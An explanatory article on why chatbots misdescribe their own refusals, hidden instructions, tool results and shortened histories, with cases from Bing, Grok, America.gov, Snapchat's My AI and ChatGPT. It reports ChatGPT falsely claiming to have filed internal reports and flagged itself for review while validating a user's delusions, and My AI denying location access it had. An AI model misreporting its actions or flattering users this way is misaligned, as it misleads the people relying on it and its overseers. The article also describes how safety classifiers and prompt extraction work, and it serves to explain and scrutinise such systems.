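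A second version followed a year after the first. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it, a cheap check called a linear probe screens all the traffic. The probe uses intermediate values that Claude's network computes anyway while it processes the text:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b

Here the h's are the network's intermediate values, and the w's and b are numbers the probe learned from examples. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the request and reply together. In a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, puts the added computation at a fortieth of that needed to run its basic request-and-reply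 classifier on every exchange.

In the system Anthropic describes, the probe uses numbers computed inside Claude's network, but its result goes to the surrounding software and not back to the network. Anthropic lists feeding classifier signals into how models generate responses as a direction for future research.

A refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries means that the classifiers block one in 2,000. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of a million queries seek dangerous help and the classifiers catch 95 of them. They would also block about 500 harmless queries, so roughly 84% of the blocks would be mistakes. A chatbot that explained every block by calling the request dangerous would usually be wrong.

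### Three refusals that look alike

Full Fact's explainer reports asking an AI assistant for the easiest crime to commit. The assistant replied that it "can't help with that", which the explainer attributes to safety layers built on top of the model. That may be right, but the same reply could come from the model's training, its system prompt or an external block.

When a model refuses because of its training, the conversation history contains the refusal in the model's own words. The cause is in the weights, so on the next turn the model can confirm that it refused but has to work out why, perhaps from published policies it learned about in training.

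A refusal can also come from an instruction in the system prompt, which is part of the model's context. Microsoft's early instructions for Bing, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, included a rule against disclosing the chatbot's internal alias, "Sydney". If the chatbot refused to give its alias, it could have quoted this rule as the reason, but doing so would have broken the rule. Providers can change these instructions at any time, so a new refusal may result from a recently added rule.

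An external block leaves the least evidence. The context may contain the blocked message, part of a reply, a stock sentence from the software, or none of these.

### Asking the model why it refused

In the example below, an input classifier wrongly blocks a safety question. The user sees the same thing in all three versions of the last step, but the model receives a different history in each.

| What the user sees | What the model receives |
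|---|---|
| A question about removing limescale from a kettle, then an answer recommending vinegar | The system prompt and the question, from which it writes the answer |
| A second question, asking whether it is safe to add bleach to the vinegar, then a notice that the chatbot can't help with this request | Nothing, because the classifier stops the message before the model runs |
| A third message: "Why did you refuse?" | **If the software deleted the second message:** the limescale question, the vinegar answer and "Why did you refuse?" |
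| The same third message | **If it left the second message without a reply:** the limescale question, the vinegar answer, the bleach question and "Why did you refuse?" |
| The same third message | **If it inserted a stock refusal:** the limescale question, the vinegar answer, the bleach question, "I can't help with that" under the assistant's name, and "Why did you refuse?" |

If the software deleted the second message, the model will probably reply that it didn't refuse anything and point to its advice about vinegar. This reply accurately describes the model's context, but the user can see the notice on the screen and may take the reply for a lie. The model might also apologize for a refusal it has no record of, just because the user mentioned one.

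When the bleach question is left unanswered, the model can detect that something is missing. It may answer the question now and warn that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, or it could attribute the gap to a technical fault. A classifier, an outage or a user pressing the stop button could each leave a message unanswered, and the model has little evidence to distinguish between them.

The stock refusal is likely to produce the most convincing wrong answer. If the history shows the assistant refusing a question about bleach and the user asks why, the model may say it was worried about toxic gas. But the model wasn't running when the classifier blocked the message, so it had no such worry. If nothing else in the history marks the refusal as inserted, the model can't distinguish it from a trained refusal, because the context is the same. The model could also withdraw the refusal and answer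 the question, which might leave the user thinking that persistence had changed its mind.

An output block can cause the opposite confusion. Suppose the model wrote a full answer about bleach, and the app hid it from the user but kept it in the history. If the user then asked why the model had refused, it could correctly reply that it had already answered.

The first version is closest to Anthropic's advice for developers who use Claude. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells them to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the block, or to clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If they left the bleach question in place, the same classifier would probably block the third message, and the user would get no answer. The page's sample code clears the whole conversation, so the model would receive "Why did you refuse?" as an opening message.

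Claude Opus 5 has classifiers that block requests to repeat its internal reasoning word for word, but Anthropic says they don't affect conversational questions such as "why did you do that?" A user whose third message demands the exact reasoning behind a refusal may therefore trigger a second refusal.

### The reason given to the calling program

The calling program often receives a reason for a refusal that the model doesn't receive. Along with the "refusal" code and the policy category, Anthropic sends a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other general harms. If the block doesn't fit any of these, the category and explanation are empty.

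These details arrive in separate fields alongside the reply. The model receives them on the next turn only if the developer's software copies them into the context. The same is true of OpenAI's moderation scores, which are returned alongside the generated text.

*Streaming refusals*, the earlier version of Anthropic's instructions, gives a sample response that has the refusal code but no category or explanation, and warns developers that they must write the message shown to the user themselves. The wording of a block notice may therefore come from the app's developer, who might have known only that something in the conversation had set off a classifier.

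Developers can also miss a block. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists refusal among the normal ways for a response to end, along with finishing the answer and reaching the length limit. A refused response carries the standard HTTP success code, so a monitoring system that counts only errors won't detect it.

The "refusal" code doesn't always show whether a classifier or the model refused. Anthropic's page on streaming refusals describes the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but its billing guide for Claude Fable 5 says that both kinds carry the code and that the category identifies the classifier responsible. People who test models also need this distinction. Inspect, the testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, labels classifier blocks "content_filter" and passes on the category and explanation.

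The category also roughly indicates how likely the block is to be a mistake. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if they fall under biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for such blocks in the cyber and general-harm categories. A program that receives "cyber" therefore has more reason to suspect an error than one that receives "bio". The program can show the user the category or, in some cases, send the request to another model. If it also adds a line about the block to the model's context, the model can correctly answer "Why did you refuse?"

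## Hidden instructions and unannounced policy changes, from 2023

The system prompt is the one component around the model that the model can see, and it receives the whole prompt for every reply. A classifier, by contrast, can stop a message without leaving anything in the model's context. Users usually see none of the system prompt, so a chatbot can describe a rule correctly when they can only guess at it, and still misidentify where the rule came from.

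### A rule without a history

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot with twelve rules in its system prompt. On Tuesday a fire closes the shop's warehouse, and a manager adds a thirteenth rule, "Do not give delivery dates." On Wednesday a customer asks the chatbot why it has stopped giving delivery dates.

The model receives only the thirteen rules and the question, not Monday's version of the prompt, the manager's name, the news of the fire or the date of the edit. If the shop had opened two years ago with all thirteen rules, the model would receive the same text, and every possible reply would have the same probability.

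The model would be correct to answer "I don't give delivery dates," but "I have never been able to give delivery dates" is false, and the model would be just as likely to say it if it were true. The customer's word "stopped" suggests a change, and the model may accept that there was one, though it might do so just as readily if the customer had misremembered. It may also give a reason, perhaps that delivery times vary by region, that would make sense for such a rule but has nothing to do with the fire.

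A deleted rule leaves even less evidence. Once the warehouse reopens and the manager removes the rule, the chatbot gives dates again, and in a new conversation it may deny that it ever refused.

Some contexts do contain hints of a change. If the customer kept Monday's conversation open, the history may include a promise of delivery by Thursday that the current prompt forbids. The model could infer that the rule is new, or it could apologize for the promise as a mistake, even though it was allowed on Monday. The content of a rule can also suggest that someone added it late. *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a 2025 column in the technology newsletter Platformer, mentions that Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude and found many "hotfixes", short additions that address problems discovered after release. One told Claude, whose knowledge ended in October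 2024, to recognize Trump as president. Claude could infer that someone wrote that line after the election, but not the exact date or which other lines were equally recent.

### Bing's "permanent" rules

In February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine, users published its hidden instructions. One told the chatbot not to disclose its alias, "Sydney". Another told it to decline when users asked to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

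Microsoft confirmed to The Verge, a technology news site, that the rules were genuine and said they were part of a list it was still adjusting. A chatbot that told a user its rules were permanent would have been wrong, even though it was repeating its context accurately.

More than one user had already obtained much the same text. As with the document that Weiss recovered from Claude Opus 4.5, this suggested that the chatbot had not made the text up. The match was weaker evidence that the text was complete, and it couldn't show how long Microsoft would keep using that text.

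### Grok's changed instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network. In 2025, xAI had to explain three unannounced changes in Grok's behavior.

The first came in February, when users of X pointed out that Grok's system prompt now contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone, and added in a separate post that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The company removed the line after people noticed it. Babuschkin wrote that Musk had played no part.

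Grok's own account was accurate but incomplete. TechCrunch, another technology news site, reported that the reasoning Grok displayed before an answer mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Trump, which broadly matched what Babuschkin confirmed. But the prompt contained nothing about the employee, the missing approval or Musk's involvement, so the public had to rely on xAI's statements for those details. Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompts. He had a point, since an order to hide the prompt would have made the instruction about Musk and Trump harder to find.

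Nolan reports that after xAI removed the line, Grok told Fortune that Musk "amplifies disinformation". In a new conversation, the model would have received no sign that its instructions had discouraged that answer days earlier.

The second change came on 14 May. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including a request to confirm a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted. xAI ignored reporters until late the next day, when it posted that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the Grok bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to the company, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke internal policy. xAI did not name the person responsible.

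Platformer reported that before xAI offered an explanation, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its system prompt, and gave her what it said was the text of the change. Tufekci and Platformer both warned that an apparently leaked prompt may be made up.

xAI's statement partly supports Grok's explanation, because both attribute the replies to a prompt edit on a political topic. It doesn't confirm the wording that Grok gave Tufekci. Grok may have copied the instruction from its context. But X users were already speculating that someone at xAI had interfered, and a model that receives such posts, or a question that assumes interference, can write an instruction to fit. "Unauthorized" is a different kind of claim, because it concerns xAI's rules for its staff. The text of an instruction normally doesn't show whether the person who added it had permission.

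Other evidence for a prompt edit came from two outside computer scientists, who told the news site 404 Media that editing the prompt is how one would change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects. A provider can also make a chatbot keep returning to one subject without writing any instruction. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost anything. The company had located the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplified them. A model altered in this way has no instruction to quote, though it could still make one up if a user asked.

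xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps dated versions of files. It also promised a check so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

People could therefore read Grok's published prompt when its behavior changed again. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. When users asked what had happened, it replied that Musk's recent "tweaks" had turned down its "woke filters". Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, independent of the underlying language model. According to xAI, this code had been active for 16 hours and had inserted old instructions the company no longer meant to use. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

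If xAI's account is right, the model received the old instructions and could have quoted them, but had no reason to treat them as old. Grok's description of a deliberate decision by Musk contradicted xAI's description of an accident. Musk had announced a few days earlier that Grok was much improved, so Grok's version may have come from posts on X rather than its instructions.

Days before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July. Many readers blamed this line, but the company later blamed instructions that its code had inserted separately. A published prompt can be genuine and still leave out part of the context that the software assembles. xAI's explanation came from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders could not inspect the upstream code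 to check it.

### America.gov, 29 and 30 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the US government. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites.

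On the first day, many of its answers contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, an Associated Press article (Weissert, 2026), lists several. The chatbot said that federal sources did not show fraud that changed the 2020 election, and that recent warming came largely from human emissions. Asked about a Trump run in 2028, it cited the constitutional limit of two elections. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump had rebranded as the Department of War.

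The refusals began that same day. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot was asked again about 2020 and replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached.

By the next day, journalists and users had many pairs of answers to compare. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* collected these:

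| Question | Answer on 29 September | Answer on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was there widespread voter fraud in 2020? | No, official findings did not show fraud that changed the result | "I do not provide political commentary" |
| Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | No, inflation was not at a historic high | The same refusal |
| How many people will lose Medicaid and other services because of Trump's budget law? | An official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034 | No political commentary or estimates of how laws will change benefits |
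| Did the law make the poorest Americans poorer and the richest richer, on average? | "Yes" | No political commentary or assessments of how laws affected income groups |
| How many children will die because of cuts to foreign aid? | A study's estimate of 4.5 million additional deaths under age five by 2030 | No political commentary or "estimates of deaths from legislation" |

The division between the two days was less clear than the table suggests. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked about grocery prices on the first day. The chatbot answered in the morning, refused in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP news agency report, describes a refusal on 30 September to discuss fraud in 2020. But that day the chatbot still rejected the "worst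 inflation" claim, which it had refused to discuss with another journalist.

Different people also got different results at about the same time. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer when Lotz asked who won in 2020 at around 9:15 a.m. on 30 September. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article came out that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz's questions again.

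In its refusals, the chatbot stated the rule in the present tense and did not mention a change. "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information," it told Lotz, and it listed election results among the political commentary it does not provide. It had provided election results the day before. If a new instruction caused the refusal, the model would have had the rule without the date it was added. The present tense would then be accurate, but a user could easily think the rule had always applied. When Lotz's outlet, Axios, questioned the chatbot, it replied that it couldn't "share or reconstruct internal instructions".

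The White House did not explain why the chatbot's answers changed. An official told AFP, "without elaborating", that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information, according to NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* reports that CNN had asked about the original answers and received an unsigned email with a similar promise. The promise of updates is consistent with a deliberate restriction, a repair or routine maintenance. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

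Several headlines claimed more than the evidence supported. Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story says that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article establishes only that the answers changed. The New Republic's headline attributes the change to Trump, while its text says only that "it appears that someone" at the GSA had adjusted the chatbot.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at a federal agency, suggested some harmless explanations to Lotz. A question might be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that its treatment varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. Or the site might reuse stored replies, which America.gov says it may keep for up to two hours.

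Chance is easy to underestimate here. If the chatbot refuses a question with probability r every time, with no change in its settings, then

p(answer on day one, refusal on day two) = (1 − r) × r

This probability is largest, at 25%, when r is 50%. Then, if a hundred people each tried the question once a day, about 25 would have screenshots of an answer followed by a refusal, and they are the most likely to post them. About 25 others would have screenshots in the opposite order, which are less interesting when everyone is looking for censorship. Stored replies could make the pattern look more deliberate, because if one refusal were stored, everyone who sent the same question in the next two hours might receive it.

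Chance alone still seems unlikely to explain all of this. Refusals on several topics appeared within hours of embarrassing answers, and different people received the phrase "political commentary" in slightly different sentences. A filter's fixed message would normally have the same wording every time, so the variation fits a model writing its own refusals from a shared instruction. But that instruction could have been in the prompt from the beginning, with the model applying it inconsistently. A single new rule also doesn't easily explain why the answers returned on both days, though someone may have added a rule and then withdrawn it. The screenshots can't show which of these happened or who made the decision.

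*The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reports that when a user typed "play Minecraft", the chatbot recited a bureaucratic version of the poem that ends the video game, and would then deny having done so. Separate software may have supplied the poem and left it out of the conversation history, so that the model never received the text. That would explain the denial, but this is a guess because the developers haven't explained how the feature works.

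On 7 October, Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026) reviewed how the chatbot could help people with taxes, passports and voting. The review calls the chatbot "strictly nonpartisan" and attributes some of its limits to its instructions as a federal service. It doesn't mention the changed answers, so a reader who first heard of America.gov from the review would have no reason to think the limits had changed.

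### Detecting a change by repeated testing

Researchers can get better evidence than screenshots provide by asking a chatbot the same questions many times on a schedule. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) did this with ChatGPT around the US midterm elections of November 2026 and reported the results in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026).

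The researchers recruited people in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the election and 167 about a week after it. A browser extension sent each question four times through the participant's own ChatGPT account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. By comparing the two answers from the same setting, the researchers could measure how much ChatGPT's replies vary by chance, a measurement missing from the America.gov screenshots.

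The sources ChatGPT cited changed abruptly. Before the election, 78% of its answers to questions seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into the product. After the election, none did. ChatGPT also became more likely to name a candidate when participants stated a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for. It named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election (0.3%) and 34 of 616 after it (5.5%).

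Random variation is very unlikely to explain the fall from 78% to zero. But the researchers had also put the second set of questions in the past tense where that made sense, so people now asked whom they *should have* voted for. OpenAI may have switched off the voting source after election day, or the new wording may no longer have triggered it. Asking the original questions after the election would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The post describes its analysis as preliminary and doesn't give a cause.

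### Keeping instructions confidential without lying

Providers have reasons to keep system prompts private. A company may have spent months on its instructions and not want a rival to copy them. A full list of restrictions can help people get around them. Some instructions contain harmless secrets, such as the solution to a puzzle the chatbot is running. A business may also not want to explain every rule to every customer.

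Both OpenAI and Anthropic let their models keep instructions secret, within limits. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells models to refuse when a user probes for privileged instructions, without confirming or denying what the instructions contain. It also tells them not to mislead users by default, so a model that declines to recite a rule shouldn't invent a false one in its place.

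Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar position. Claude may decline to share its system prompt or to name the model behind a product, but it should not deny being Claude. It should basically never lie, and the document counts false impressions created through technically true statements as deception. By this standard, Claude also can't claim to have no system prompt. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, regardless of a business's instructions, so they can look for help elsewhere, though it doesn't have to say why.

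In the bookshop, Claude should therefore tell the customer that it can't give delivery dates, so the customer can telephone instead. If Claude had been told about the fire and the manager ordered it to say the warehouse was running normally, it should refuse. Without any information about the fire, it might repeat the false claim in good faith. A rule against lying wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only claims the model has some reason to believe are false.

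The constitution also says Claude should follow unexplained rules if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Its example is an airline whose chatbot must not discuss the weather. A new employee might assume that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and Claude should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt. That seems a reasonable way to decide whether to obey, but a model that has come up with a plausible reason can then present it to the customer as the airline's actual reason.

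### What published prompts can settle

A dated archive gives users some of the information that the model lacks. Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps earlier versions, so a reader can compare two of them and see which lines are new. However, it leaves out the versions used with web search and other features. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, and each change on GitHub is dated. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec but has generally not published ChatGPT's full system prompt, and Google has generally kept the Gemini app's prompt private too. In 2025, OpenAI committed to being open about significant changes to its models' behavior made through system messages, but the company decides which changes are significant.

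Even a complete archive of prompts would often omit the reason for a change. In the bookshop, it would show that the thirteenth rule appeared on Tuesday. A customer might connect this with news of a fire, but the archive wouldn't show whether the manager added the rule because of it.

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that outsiders can learn how a chatbot works only if its company tells them. She made this argument to The Verge in August 2025, after Grok produced several explanations for its brief suspension from X. She pointed out that what a language model writes about itself is not guaranteed to be true. She wants companies to publish their prompts, their training data and the human feedback they use in training.

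Her argument is strongest on who made a change, why and when, because these are facts about people at a company and may exist only in its records. It claims too much about whether the behavior changed at all, since an audit like CITP's can establish that without the company's help. A company's statement can also be incomplete or self-serving. xAI's accounts in February and May 2025 each blamed an unnamed individual, and outsiders couldn't check either account.

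America.gov might be easier to investigate than Grok, because a federal agency runs it. Journalists can file requests under the Freedom of Information Act for earlier versions of the prompt and emails about them, although the agency could withhold some of these under the law's exemptions. If the prompt did change on 29 or 30 September, those records would be the best way to find out who changed it and why.

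## Tools and shortened conversation history, from 2023

A model that follows a hidden instruction at least has the instruction in its context. It usually has less information about the actions it takes through tools. When a chatbot sends an email or looks up an order, another program does the work, and the model receives only the text that program returns. The model's copy of the conversation can also be incomplete, because software removes or shortens earlier messages that remain on the user's screen.

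### What happens during a tool call

OpenAI launched "function calling", which lets its models request actions from a developer's own programs, in June 2023, according to the chatbot company Kommunicate. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains the process with an app that tells horoscopes:

1. The app sends the model a question, "What is my horoscope? I am an Aquarius", and a description of a tool. The description gives the tool's name, explains that it gets today's horoscope, and asks for a star sign.
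2. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and "Aquarius", then stops.
3. The app runs the code for that tool.
4. The app adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model writes its reply or requests another tool.

The guide includes the tool's code, which returns the same joke prediction for every sign on every day: "Next Tuesday you will befriend a baby otter." The tool is described as returning today's horoscope, and a single question gives the model no way to find out that the prediction never changes. If the user asks how the prediction was made, the model might well give an astrological explanation, such as the position of Saturn.

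The model does nothing during step 3. The code could take a millisecond or an hour to run, and the context would be the same unless the result included a time. The model also depends on a tool to tell the current time. In Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a user asks what time it is, the application runs a function called get_time, and the model repeats the result down to the second. If the computer's clock were an hour slow, the model's answer would be too.

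OpenAI lets developers choose the format of a tool's result. One sample reply in its guide ends "and I've sent that email to Bob." The model can write this after the tool returns only a word such as "success". The tool could return the same word whether Bob received the email, the tool queued the email and it bounced an hour later, or the developer had left the tool in a test mode that sends nothing.

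In a made-up example, 30 of 1,000 emails never arrive, and the tool returns an error for 10 of them and "success" for the other 20. A model that accurately reports these results will claim to have sent 990 emails and be wrong about 20 of them, or 2%. That error rate is low, but asking the model "Are you sure?" won't reduce it further. The model would need a second source, such as a tool that searches the inbox for bounced messages.

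Permissions cause similar trouble. A tool's description may explain how to search a folder without mentioning which folders the user's account can open. If the tool returns "access denied", the model can pass that on. If it returns an empty list, the model may tell the user there are no contracts from 2024, even though there are fifty in a folder the account can't open.

Developers also withhold details from the model for good reasons. OpenAI advises them not to make a model supply information that the app already has. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the app's code should supply the order number for the refund instead of the model, which could mistype it. But the model's request then doesn't identify the order, so if the app attaches the wrong one, the model might have nothing to compare it with.

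OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how a program can make the tool calls and return a smaller result to the model. For example, a program might request prices from 40 suppliers, get no answer from three, and return only the lowest figure. The model would then report that figure as the cheapest price, with nothing in its input to show that three suppliers were missing. OpenAI recommends direct tool calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model, which would avoid some of these cases.

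### Snapchat's My AI and the user's location

In April 2023, Snap announced that it would offer its chatbot My AI, which ran on OpenAI's models, to all 750 million monthly users of Snapchat. Users soon noticed that it gave false answers about their location. *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* (Kahn and Robison, 2023) reports that David An, a student and software developer, got My AI to print its instructions. They included the user's city and local time, and a direction not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue". Whenever An asked whether it knew where he was, My AI replied that it had no access to his location.

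In widely shared screenshots, My AI told a user that it didn't know their location and then told them where to find the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison got similar results when they tried it.

The instruction didn't tell the chatbot to deny anything, and a direct question about location would seem to make the location relevant. The model may have treated an order to keep quiet as an order to deny. Its training text probably also contained many statements that chatbots can't know where their users are, which was true of most chatbots at the time.

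The McDonald's answer probably needed more than the name of a city. Snap's *An Explainer* (2023), published five days after Kahn and Robison's article, confirms that My AI could use a user's Snapchat location and suggest nearby places from Snapchat's map. If other software looked up the restaurant only after the user asked for one, the user's exact position may not have been in the context at the time of the denial. The city would have been there if An's copy of the instructions was accurate. An got that copy from the chatbot itself, so it is weaker evidence than Snap's statement, but both indicate that My AI had some access to location.

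Snap said My AI could access a user's location only if the user had agreed to share it with Snapchat. It also updated the chatbot to make clear whether it had a user's location. But Snap warned that if a user stopped sharing, the change might take "a little time" to reach My AI. During that delay, the model could still receive the user's city, and it couldn't check the setting on their phone.

Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Kahn and Robison that it was reasonable to expect a chatbot to describe its privacy settings straightforwardly. She added that asking the chatbot was no substitute for reading the app's privacy statement. Snap's update shows that a provider can improve how its chatbot describes those settings, but the delay is a reason to read the privacy statement as she advised.

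### The report that ChatGPT could not file

My AI denied having information that it had received. In 2025, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and claimed an ability it didn't have. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, had talked to it for about 300 hours. It had convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. When Brooks realized it had misled him, he told it to report itself to OpenAI.

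Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT promised Brooks to "escalate this conversation internally right now" so that OpenAI could review it. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically trigger "a critical internal system-level moderation flag", as quoted by Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. ChatGPT also said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was now marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

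Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. He concluded that ChatGPT couldn't start a human review or tell whether OpenAI's software had automatically flagged anything. Yet he found ChatGPT's claims to have filed a report so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left. The company confirmed that it hadn't. Even a former employee couldn't have settled this from the transcript alone, because such a claim can read the same whether it is true or false.

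Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that "nothing had happened" in reality. This is right about the report ChatGPT claimed to have made, but it goes a little beyond the evidence about automatic flags. A moderation classifier could have flagged some of Brooks's messages without the model receiving any sign of it, so ChatGPT could have been right about a flag by accident.

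Adler also ran the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. They rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. So OpenAI had software that could have detected the problem, but Adler told Nolan that its signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

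If OpenAI had given ChatGPT a reporting tool, the model's context would have contained a description of the tool, and a real report would have added a request and a result. Even then, the context would have shown only that a program had accepted the report, not whether anyone at OpenAI had read it.

Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself several times. Adler found that their replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalization settings. A less persistent user might never have written to them, because ChatGPT had already promised a review. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. The spokesperson listed referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards and reminders to take breaks, but didn't mention false claims about reporting.

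### How much of a long conversation the model receives

The conversation between Brooks and ChatGPT ran to more than a million words. English text usually has about four tokens for every three words, so the conversation would be at least 1.3 million tokens long. A context of 128,000 tokens, a common size in recent years, would hold less than a tenth of it.

The space for earlier messages is what remains after everything else:

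space for history = context size − instructions and tool text − space reserved for the reply

In a small context of 8,000 tokens, if the instructions and tool descriptions use 2,000 and the software reserves 1,000 for the reply, 5,000 remain for the conversation. A conversation of 9,000 tokens is then 4,000 too long.

The simplest way to shorten a conversation is to drop the oldest messages. Suppose a conversation has 30 exchanges, each a question and answer totaling 300 tokens, and only 5,000 tokens can be kept. The software keeps the latest 16 exchanges and removes the first 14, but the user can still scroll up and read all 30.

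A provider can shorten the conversation history available to a chatbot by adding tools, because tool descriptions count against the context. Ten new tools with descriptions of 150 tokens each would reduce the space for history to 3,500 tokens, or 11 exchanges, so the chatbot would lose five more exchanges. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and its newer models can search for rarely used tools and load them only when needed.

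The reserve has also grown, because many models now write long private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI recommends that developers new to these models set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, more than three times the whole context in the example. If the reserve is too small, the model can use it all on reasoning and produce no visible answer. The API then returns the status "incomplete" and the reason to the calling program, which might not pass them on to the model, as with the reason for a classifier's refusal.

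### Questions about the missing part

If the software shortens a conversation by removing the first 14 exchanges and adds no note, the 15th becomes the start of what the model receives, and the model may have no sign that anything came before it.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot early on that she is planning a wedding for 80 guests and that her aunt is allergic to nuts. By the 30th exchange, the software has removed both facts from the conversation history. When she asks how many guests are coming, the model answers 80 because a message still in the history mentions eight tables of ten. To her, the chatbot seems to remember the whole conversation.

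Then she asks which relative has the allergy. The remaining messages contain a menu without nuts but don't explain why. The model may reply that she hasn't mentioned an allergy, because the message where she did is no longer in its context. Or it may pick a relative, since the question implies that one has an allergy and training tends to favor giving some answer over none. Because the model answered correctly about the guests, she has little reason to doubt it if it wrongly names her aunt.

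Software that shortens the conversation history can also drop instructions. If a user asked for short answers in her first message, the answers may grow longer once the software removes that message. When she complains, the model may apologize for overlooking her request, although the request was no longer in its context.

### Summaries and stored memories

Software can replace old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. In the 8,000-token example, a 500-token summary leaves 4,500 tokens for recent messages, enough for 15 exchanges. The summary has to cover the 15 older exchanges, also 4,500 tokens, in a ninth of the space.

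Long conversations need this repeatedly. When the context fills up again, the software summarizes the old summary together with the messages that followed it. If each round preserves a particular detail with a probability of 80%, the chance that the detail survives five rounds is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

Shortening the history may also change the details that are kept. "We might invite 80 people" could become "80 guests", and the model can't check the new wording because the original message is no longer in the history.

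OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ways to condense the earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI provides this to developers under the name "compaction". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it announced that its Claude apps would automatically summarize earlier parts of long conversations so that users could keep going. This is probably better for users than a chat that stops or silently loses its first half. But the model then works from a condensed version while the user still has the full conversation on the screen, so the model's replies may conflict with what the user can see was said.

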